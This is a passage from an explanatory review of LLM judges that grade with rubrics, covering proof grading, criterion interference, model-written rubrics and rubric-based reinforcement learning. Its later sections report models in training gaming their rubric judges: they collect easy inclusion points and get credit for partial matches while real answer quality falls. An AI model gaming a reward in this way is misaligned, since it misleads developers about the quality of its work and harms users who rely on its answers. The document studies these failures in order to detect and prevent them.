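Without a marking scheme or reference solution, every judge scored the proofs too high, by 0.92 to 2.61 points out of 7. The marking scheme removed most of this inflation, and it helped all six judges more than the reference solution did. The judges also ranked the proofs better with the marking scheme. For example, DeepSeek-R1's rank correlation with the experts rose from 0.10 to 0.45.

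Five of the six judges are reasoning models, so the table shows that judges which reason at length can inflate scores badly when they have no rubric. It doesn't show that the reasoning caused the inflation. GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning judge, was slightly more generous than any of the others when it had neither document.

Adding the reference solution to the marking scheme raised all six judges' scores again, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The judges may have scored solutions higher for resembling the reference, as in Li and colleagues' experiments with reworded answers, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

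The inflation was mostly in weak proofs. With neither document, o3 scored proofs that the experts had given 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. For proofs that the experts had given 5 to 7 points, it scored 0.8 points lower without the documents than with them. A judge without a marking scheme seems to have trouble telling how much progress a proof makes, so it gives scores near the middle of the scale. Most of the proofs were weak, which helps explain why the average bias was positive.

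Judges that received a marking scheme got the same one the experts had used, so they could apply the experts' own standard. They might lack that advantage elsewhere. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 newly generated schemes for the same problems, its agreement with the experts fell.

### The same scheme with stricter instructions

A judge given a marking scheme can still reason as it likes, so Ma and colleagues gave three judges the same documents with different instructions. One prompt offered minimal guidance. A flexible prompt told the judge to follow the scheme but accept valid alternative approaches, while a strict prompt told it to follow the scheme literally and penalise any deviation.

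| Judge | Bias, minimal | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict | Rank correlation, flexible | Rank correlation, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.17 | −0.01 | −0.30 | 0.502 | 0.457 |
| o4-mini | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.476 | 0.443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.83 | +0.63 | +0.32 | 0.529 | 0.475 |

The strict prompt lowered every judge's scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points compared with the flexible one. That removed about half of the inflation in o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it made o3, which had been almost unbiased, too severe. All three judges also ranked the proofs slightly less accurately. The drop may come from the instruction to penalise deviations, which could lower scores even if the judges reasoned just as freely.

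Another version had the judge decide whether the proof was correct and list its main errors before scoring it in a second pass. This also lowered scores, reducing the bias from +0.76 to +0.32 for o4-mini, from +0.73 to +0.53 for DeepSeek-R1, and from −0.01 to −0.10 for o3. Ranking improved only for o4-mini. Asking a judge to critique its own assessment, a freer kind of extra reasoning, had no consistent effect. It raised o4-mini's bias from +0.70 to +0.86 and lowered o3's from +0.06 to −0.06.

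Lower scores aren't always more accurate. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) used six current models to grade a university discrete mathematics exam. Under the baseline instructions, the judges sometimes deducted too many points and overlooked valid partial reasoning. A prompt that asked for liberal partial credit reduced the average error per question for every model family. Developers therefore need to know whether a judge scores too high or too low before they tighten its instructions.

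### Arguing for every possible grade

A different kind of structure prevents the judge from committing itself to one score early on. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, had a judge write a justification for each of the eight grades from 0 to 7. The same model then examined these grades one at a time and rated, from 1 to 5, how fair each one was. In round t, the method examines the grade with the highest value of

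average rating + c × √(2 ln t / N),

where the average rating runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling, N is the number of times the judge has already examined that grade, and c controls how much the method explores. The second term is larger for grades that the judge has examined less often. The method therefore keeps checking alternatives while gradually concentrating on the most defensible grade.

This should counteract sharpening, because a judge inclined towards a high grade also has to make the case for a lower one.

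The method improved chance-corrected agreement by 26.4% over ProofGrader, the best set-up from Ma and colleagues' study, and reduced the grading error by 14%. Neither number shows whether the remaining errors were mostly overestimates or underestimates. The human-made test set is small, with 48 solutions to six problems. Two human experts still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them.

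### One criterion per request

The procedure's second step, judging criteria separately, has the clearest test of its own. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 3,486 cases in which a judge has to decide whether a response meets one criterion. On part of this collection, they varied whether the judge saw all the criteria at once or one per request, and whether it wrote a rationale before its verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria:

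| | GPT-4.1, no rationale | GPT-4.1, rationale first | Qwen2.5-32B, no rationale | Qwen2.5-32B, rationale first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria in one request | 63.4 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 69.9 |
| One criterion per request | 75.5 | 82.2 | 69.0 | 77.4 |

Grading each criterion in a separate request raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points, and adding a rationale raised it by 7 to 9. The rationale helped about as much when the judge saw all the criteria at once as when it saw only one, so reasoning and rubric-bound grading are compatible. A judge can reason freely about a narrow question, such as whether a reply mentions anything invented after 1890, while separate requests keep its answer from affecting its grades on other criteria.

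However, Pan and colleagues built the collection in a way that favours separate requests. They had four models judge all the criteria at once and kept only the cases on which the models disagreed, which are the ones where judging everything together gives unstable results. They also took many of their reference labels from models that judged one criterion at a time and gave reasons. Two human annotators agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels, so the labels are useful, but the real advantage of separate requests may be smaller than the table shows.

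Pan and colleagues also measured how much the choice of judge changes a benchmark score. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B graded the same responses from a smaller model. When they judged all the criteria at once without a rationale, GPT-4o gave a score of 80% and GPT-5.1 gave 55%. When they judged each criterion in a separate request and wrote a rationale, GPT-4o's score fell and GPT-5.1's rose. All three scores then lay between 62% and 74%, so the gap between the highest and lowest shrank from 25 points to 12. This is evidence that the judges became more consistent with each other, but the correct score is unknown because these responses had no human scores.

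Role-playing, as in the lighthouse example, was one of the hardest areas. Four judges were right on 71% to 82% of the criteria about keeping a role or persona. Pan and colleagues attribute this to criteria that don't clearly define what counts as correct. Splitting "stays in character" into checkable parts might help, though they did not test this.

Separate requests also use more compute. The benchmarks that Pan and colleagues drew on have almost five criteria per instruction on average, so a judge needs nearly five requests instead of one, and rationales make each response longer. A structured rationale may save some compute by reducing the need for built-in thinking. Apollo Research (2026) compared models that assign severity scores and found that built-in thinking helped small models but not the strongest ones. It suggests that this might be because the output format already required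 an extensive structured rationale.

### Locked checklists and the human scale

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* tested RULERS with four judges on four kinds of text and used quadratically weighted kappa to measure agreement. RULERS did better than every other method in 14 of the 16 combinations. The two exceptions were Llama models grading summaries.

The other methods had no calibration, the conversion to the human scale, which RULERS learned from 200 texts with human scores. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave one judge's direct scores the same kind of calibration. These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

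| Texts | Direct score | Direct score, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone produced between a third and a little over half of the improvement. It replaces each of the judge's scores with the human score at the same percentile in the sample. This gives the judge's scores roughly the same distribution as the human ones, so it should remove most of the average inflation when new texts resemble the sample. It would do the same for a judge that reasons freely.

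Matching positions can't improve a ranking, because it never moves one text above another. RULERS's remaining advantage over the calibrated direct scores must therefore come mostly from ordering the texts better. On both sets of essays, that advantage was larger than the gain from calibration.

The human scores may also explain some of the better ranking. Before matching positions, the system fits a regression that predicts the human score. In RULERS, the regression receives a separate score for each quality in the rubric, so it can estimate how much weight human graders give to organisation or language. The regression for direct scoring receives only one number, so it can't estimate these weights. A fairer test would let a judge reason freely, have it score each quality separately, and calibrate those scores in the same way.

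The researchers also removed one part of RULERS at a time: the locking of the checklist, the evidence requirement, and the matching of positions. Agreement fell on all four kinds of text each time, which suggests that every part contributes something. But most of the twelve drops are small compared with the sampling error. Only one is clearly larger, a fall from 0.61 to 0.50 on sentences generated from data when the matching step was removed.

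RULERS was also more consistent, staying fairly stable when the researchers reordered or paraphrased the rubric. None of the comparisons includes a judge that reasons at length without constraints, so they show that RULERS improves on simpler rubric prompts, but not how it compares with free reasoning.

A judge that follows most of the procedure but skips the last step can rank answers well and still score them too high. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade 100 artificial chatbot conversations on six criteria. The judge handled each criterion in a separate request and cited evidence, and a formula computed the total. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference scores but were too high by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact size of this bias is uncertain because a language model wrote the reference labels, and a second round of annotation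 agreed with them only moderately well.

### Structured prompts for translation

The main evidence on prompting for translation, the task Zhan and colleagues studied, comes from *TASER*, by Maheswaran, Carini and colleagues (2025). They had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 grade the same 2024 translations, using a prompt that gave detailed assessment instructions and described what to look for. They report that this structured prompt worked better than simple, open-ended ones, although open-ended prompts had worked best for earlier models not trained to reason. They give no scores for the open-ended prompts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

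With the structured prompt, o3 averaged 72.8 over the same six results as before, at low effort and without a reference translation. That is slightly above Zhan and colleagues' trained 32B judge. More reasoning effort made almost no difference to o3's score.

A good prompt may therefore achieve as much as retraining, but this comparison can't establish that. The judges are different models, and Maheswaran and colleagues warn that o3 may have seen the test data during its training. OpenAI also hides o3's full reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether it followed the instructions step by step. The results measure how well the judge ranks translations and systems, so they provide no evidence about score inflation.

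### Judges that write their own rubric

Fixed criteria are hard to write for a chatbot that may be asked anything. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of models that supply training rewards, describes judges that generate their own criteria. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one that compares two answers. Its prompt has the judge classify the task first. For mathematics, code and similar tasks, the judge solves the problem and then checks both answers against its solution. For ordinary conversation, it writes a rubric for that question, weights each criterion and justifies its choices. It then compares the answers, quoting or summarising them, and picks one.

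The prompt only partly constrains the judge, because it prescribes the steps but lets the judge choose the criteria. If a user asked Mara about her winter evenings, the judge might give atmosphere 60% of the weight and historical accuracy 10%, and the radio would hardly affect the score. A human-written rubric would prevent that, but someone would have to write it.

RM-R1 also needed training, first on reasoning written by stronger models and then by reinforcement learning. Its best version, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, while the best earlier model in the comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 78.8%. Part of that lead must come from the training. During reinforcement learning, the model received a reward of 1 for choosing the right answer and −1 for choosing the wrong one, so its results show that it ranks answers better but don't show that it inflates scores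 less.

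## When does a rubric fail to correct a judge?

A rubric can correct a judge's scores only if it describes good work accurately and the judge applies it as written. Ma and colleagues' marking schemes removed most of the inflation in proof grading, but experts wrote those schemes and also used them to produce the reference scores. Other rubrics come from less reliable sources or are used by judges that follow them less closely, and some raise scores that should fall.

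### A stricter rubric that changed little

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judge models with 48 people who had doctoral-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science. They graded more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges used an expert rubric, which allowed a proof to skip steps that a specialist would find obvious, and a stricter course rubric, which took off marks for using an advanced theorem without deriving it.

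Switching to the course rubric made little difference. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts in most fields, the correlation with the experts' scores fell from 0.69 to 0.67 and the average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. The judges' average score fell from 0.957 to 0.926 for proofs by Gemini 3.0 Pro, and from 0.883 to 0.866 for proofs by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that the judge's own idea of correctness largely overrides the instructions.

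The data don't fully support that conclusion. The experts graded only by the expert rubric, so nobody knows how far the scores should have fallen under the course rubric. If few proofs relied on underived theorems, even a judge that followed the course rubric exactly would have changed few scores. The experts' comments do suggest that some scores should have fallen further, since the experts often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip a central step.

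The evidence of leniency is firmer. With the expert rubric in their prompts, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts' 67.7%, but partly because its mistakes offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. MathArena's judges had also overscored weak proofs, despite having a detailed rubric for each problem.

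Individual transcripts show more clearly how a judge can disregard a rubric. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge wrote that answer B failed this requirement, then chose B because it explained the problem better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) reports a different error by Claude Haiku 4.5. A response could pass only if it did not ask the user for more information. Haiku correctly explained that the response asked follow-up questions and should fail, but recorded the criterion as met. The criterion described a fault, so "met" could mean that the fault was present or that the response had avoided it.

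Both mistakes came after the judge had found the relevant fact, so developers can fix them outside the judge. A program can reject any answer that breaks an essential rule, and criteria can state what a good answer does instead of what it avoids. Neither fix helps when the judge overlooks a gap in a proof. For that, Gonzalez and colleagues recommend training the judge instead of writing more detailed instructions, though they did not test this. Their result is also compatible with the much larger effect that Ma and colleagues found when they compared a marking scheme with no scheme at all. A judge may adopt a standard more readily when it has none than when it already has a conflicting one.

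### Criteria that affect one another

A judge can apply every criterion and still give verdicts that depend on what else is in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. In its experiment, each judge assessed the same answers twice, once with one criterion per request and once with up to ten criteria together.

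On HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria for grading the replies, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both times on 88.7% of the criteria, but the complete set of verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. The lower figure follows from the higher one. If each of eight or nine verdicts independently has an 88.7% chance of staying the same, all of them stay the same in 34% to 38% of cases.

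Interference grew as the list of criteria got longer. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores differed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight from the scores it gave when judging each criterion separately. Some scores rose and others fell. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when it judged them separately, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when it judged them together. The total was 6 both times, so comparing only totals would have missed both changes.

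Judging each criterion in a separate request avoids the problem, at the cost of more requests. The paper proposes a training method, SARA, that is meant to make joint judging equally stable:

1. The judge writes an evaluation of all the criteria.
2. A program cuts the evaluation into one section per criterion.
3. A slowly updated copy of the judge reads each section with only that criterion in its prompt, and computes how probable it finds each token.
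4. Training moves the judge's probabilities towards the copy's.

A second term in the training loss, with a weight of 0.4, keeps the verdicts and formatting close to what the copy would write with all the criteria in view. The method needs no human labels. The table shows how often all the verdicts on an answer matched before and after training, and how often the judge agreed with GPT-4.1 when it assessed the criteria together:

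| Judge | All verdicts match, ResearchQA | All verdicts match, HealthBench | Agreement with GPT-4.1, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% → 34% | 8% → 18% | 72.6% → 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% → 59% | 22% → 34% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% → 52% | 34% → 38% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25% → 42% | 36% → 36% | 81.5% → 81.9% |

The judges became much more consistent on ResearchQA, but their agreement with GPT-4.1 did not reliably improve. Qwen3-8B's agreement fell by four points. One reason may be that verdicts made one criterion at a time are not always the better training target. Before training, both 8-billion-parameter judges agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when they saw the criteria together than when they saw them separately. GPT-4.1 is also only another judge, so agreement with it can't establish that a verdict is right.

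### Rubrics that models write

RM-R1 and similar judges write their own rubrics. Zhang and colleagues tested what this costs in accuracy. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences and had annotators write a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Each rubric consists of two to ten yes-or-no questions. The judges then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, or with the human one. These are the percentages of correct choices for four of the seven judges:

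| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

All seven judges did 22 to 28 percentage points better with human rubrics than with their own. The numbers in the other columns are low partly because Zhang and colleagues favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. The advantage of human rubrics may be smaller on ordinary answers.

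The models' rubrics mostly checked the wrong things. Five methods of generating them recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric. In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so an answer that assumed a 3% rate passed and one that asked for the rate failed. The judge overrated the first answer even though it applied its rubric correctly.

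Generating more rubrics didn't supply the missing criteria. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 48.0% of the time with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human-written criteria per request and 85.3% with up to eight. The practical fix is therefore for people to write a few essential criteria, even if a model writes the rest. These results come from pairwise comparisons, so they show that a poor rubric leads to wrong choices but not how much it inflates scores.

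### Does a rubric capture quality at all?

Expert-written rubrics can also miss differences that experts see when they read two answers side by side. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task they judged, 51 practising lawyers either scored answers with a rubric written by legal experts or chose the better answer in each pair.

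The lawyers' choices matched the intended order of the three quality levels far better than the rubric scores did. Averaged over the tasks, the rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for the choices and 0.150 for the rubric scores. With only three levels, a small change in an average score can reverse two of them, so the gap between individual judgments is much narrower. The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer in 66.9% of comparisons, and that answer got the higher rubric score in 54.2%, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

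The rubrics seem to have checked things that answers at every level got equally right or wrong. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. For example, a memo that only mentions a clause and one that also works out its consequences could both earn the point for mentioning it.

But some of the lawyers' advantage may come from a preference for long answers, because the higher-quality answers tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the better ones and repeated 300 comparisons. They estimate that length accounts for about 66% of the margin by which the lawyers' choices beat chance. If all of that were bias, the lawyers' 66.9% would drop to about 56%, barely above the rubrics' 54.2%. It probably isn't all bias, since the prompts for excellent work called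 for depth and completeness, which require longer answers. The experiment is good evidence that these rubrics missed differences the prompts had created, but it doesn't show how well either method measures the quality of legal work.

### Judges that agree with each other but not with people

Without human scores, developers may take disagreement between judges as a sign that the rubric is unclear and rewrite it until the judges agree. Han and Kim tested whether this also brings the judges' scores closer to human scores. They divided rubrics into small clauses and had five judges apply them to a sample of texts. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, sometimes adding examples. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

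On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the disputed clauses raised the judges' agreement with each other from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The control edits left it at 0.572. Agreement with the experts did not improve. The rank correlation between the judges' average scores and the experts' went from 0.501 to 0.494, well within the margin of error, and it was 0.516 after the control edits. On HealthBench and a set of chatbot dialogues, neither kind of agreement rose enough to meet the thresholds Han and Kim had set in advance.

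Getting judges to agree on a rubric can increase score inflation. Suppose a rubric says that a summary should "cover the important points". People take this to mean the points a newcomer needs, and they give one summary 3 out of 5. Three judges each read the clause differently and give the summary 3, 4 and 5. An editor then changes the clause to "mention every main event", and all three judges give the summary a 5. They now agree, but their average bias has grown from +1 to +2.

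The editor had no way of knowing which reading the human graders used. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and a small set of human labels to decide what those clauses should mean. They also cite a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues in which dropping disputed criteria, instead of rewriting them, brought scores closer to human labels.

### Models that learn to satisfy the rubric

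All of these failures can occur when the answers are fixed. If developers use the rubric score as a reward, the model being trained also changes its answers to suit the rubric. The score can then exceed the real quality for two reasons:

judge's score − quality = (judge's score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality).

The first bracket is the judge's error in applying the rubric, and the second is the rubric's error in describing quality. A judge that applies the rubric more accurately reduces only the first error.

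Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. For comparison, three stronger models not used in training applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

When GPT-4o mini was the judge in the medical training, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it had newly begun to credit early in training, and 65% by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o mini gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only touched on the right topic. Reasoning also matters. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* found that models still learned to game judges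 that had rubrics but did not reason.

The second error persisted with the better judge. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three comparison models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. No people compared the answers, though all three comparison models leaned the same way.

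The distribution of points may explain the fall in quality. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that reward avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, that is a gain of about 13 points and a loss of 0.2. Even if the model had broken every avoidance rule, it would have lost only about 4 points. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between these weights and the fall in quality as a correlation, since they did not train with different weights.

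Inflated scores can also come from the rubric itself. Suppose a visitor asks a museum about Sunday opening, and a ten-point rubric gives one point for each of nine useful facts and one for avoiding false information. A short reply with the right time and the ticket price gets 3 points. A long reply with all nine facts and an invented offer of free entry gets 9. The judge has scored every item correctly, but a human grader might rank the short reply higher. Forcing the judge to follow this rubric step by step would leave the long reply's score inflated.

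*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces the problem to the adding up. In a sum, a model can make up for missing the most important point by collecting several easy ones. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. A group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ,

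where each q is 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it doesn't. Take three equally weighted criteria for a reply about a baby's fever: send the parents to urgent care, give the right dose, and recommend fluids. A reply that omits urgent care gets two thirds of the points from a sum but nothing from the group. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points.

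The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions with different ways of combining the criteria. Coverage is the score on checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors had written and the training never used. A judge model applied both:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
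| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the ordinary sum made the model cover more of the checklist, but the appropriateness of its answers fell by half. Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss. Making answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Even ProRubric's model ended far below the untrained one on appropriateness, because it could still collect points across groups. The effect also depends on the task, since training on the ordinary sum improved appropriateness in writing by 16 points.

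In medicine, one overall score for the whole checklist did as well as ProRubric. This complicates the usual advice to score each criterion separately and let a program add up the results. Separate scoring is useful for grading existing answers because it stops a judge from excusing a serious fault when the general impression is good. In training, however, it lets a model earn points for easy criteria while failing the one that matters.

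Adding more penalties doesn't always help either. When GPT-5.4 applied the legal rubrics in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, its deductions offset the extra points that better answers earned, and its ranking improved substantially once Yang and colleagues removed the deductions.

### When a rubric is likely to help

A rubric helps most when the judge lacks a standard that people can write down, such as how much credit a partial proof deserves or which requests a chatbot should refuse. *RubricBench* found the largest gap in safety, where judges chose correctly about 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics and around 90% or more with human ones. The people who write the rubric should have the same standard as the people whose scores the judge is meant to match. Experts may recognise good legal writing without being able to list what makes it good, and in such cases direct comparisons are a useful check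 on the rubric's ranking.

A rubric's wording should leave the judge little to interpret. Each criterion should contain one requirement, because judges tend to give full credit when an answer meets only some of several requirements. Han and Kim cite a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues in which representative examples, added context and separate requests tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. An essential requirement also needs its own rule, such as a cap on the total score, so that minor points can't make up for missing it.

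Developers can test for many of these failures before they rely on the scores. They can reorder the criteria and see whether the verdicts change, or delete the most important advice from a good answer and see whether its score falls. The medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* failed the second test before any training. Under the ordinary sum, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3. Developers still need a sample of human scores to check whether the judge's scores are too high or too low overall, with separate results for good and poor answers.

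During training, developers need to check the model repeatedly against criteria that the reward does not include. In a rerun of the medical experiment, appropriateness under the ordinary sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, while the rubric score rose.
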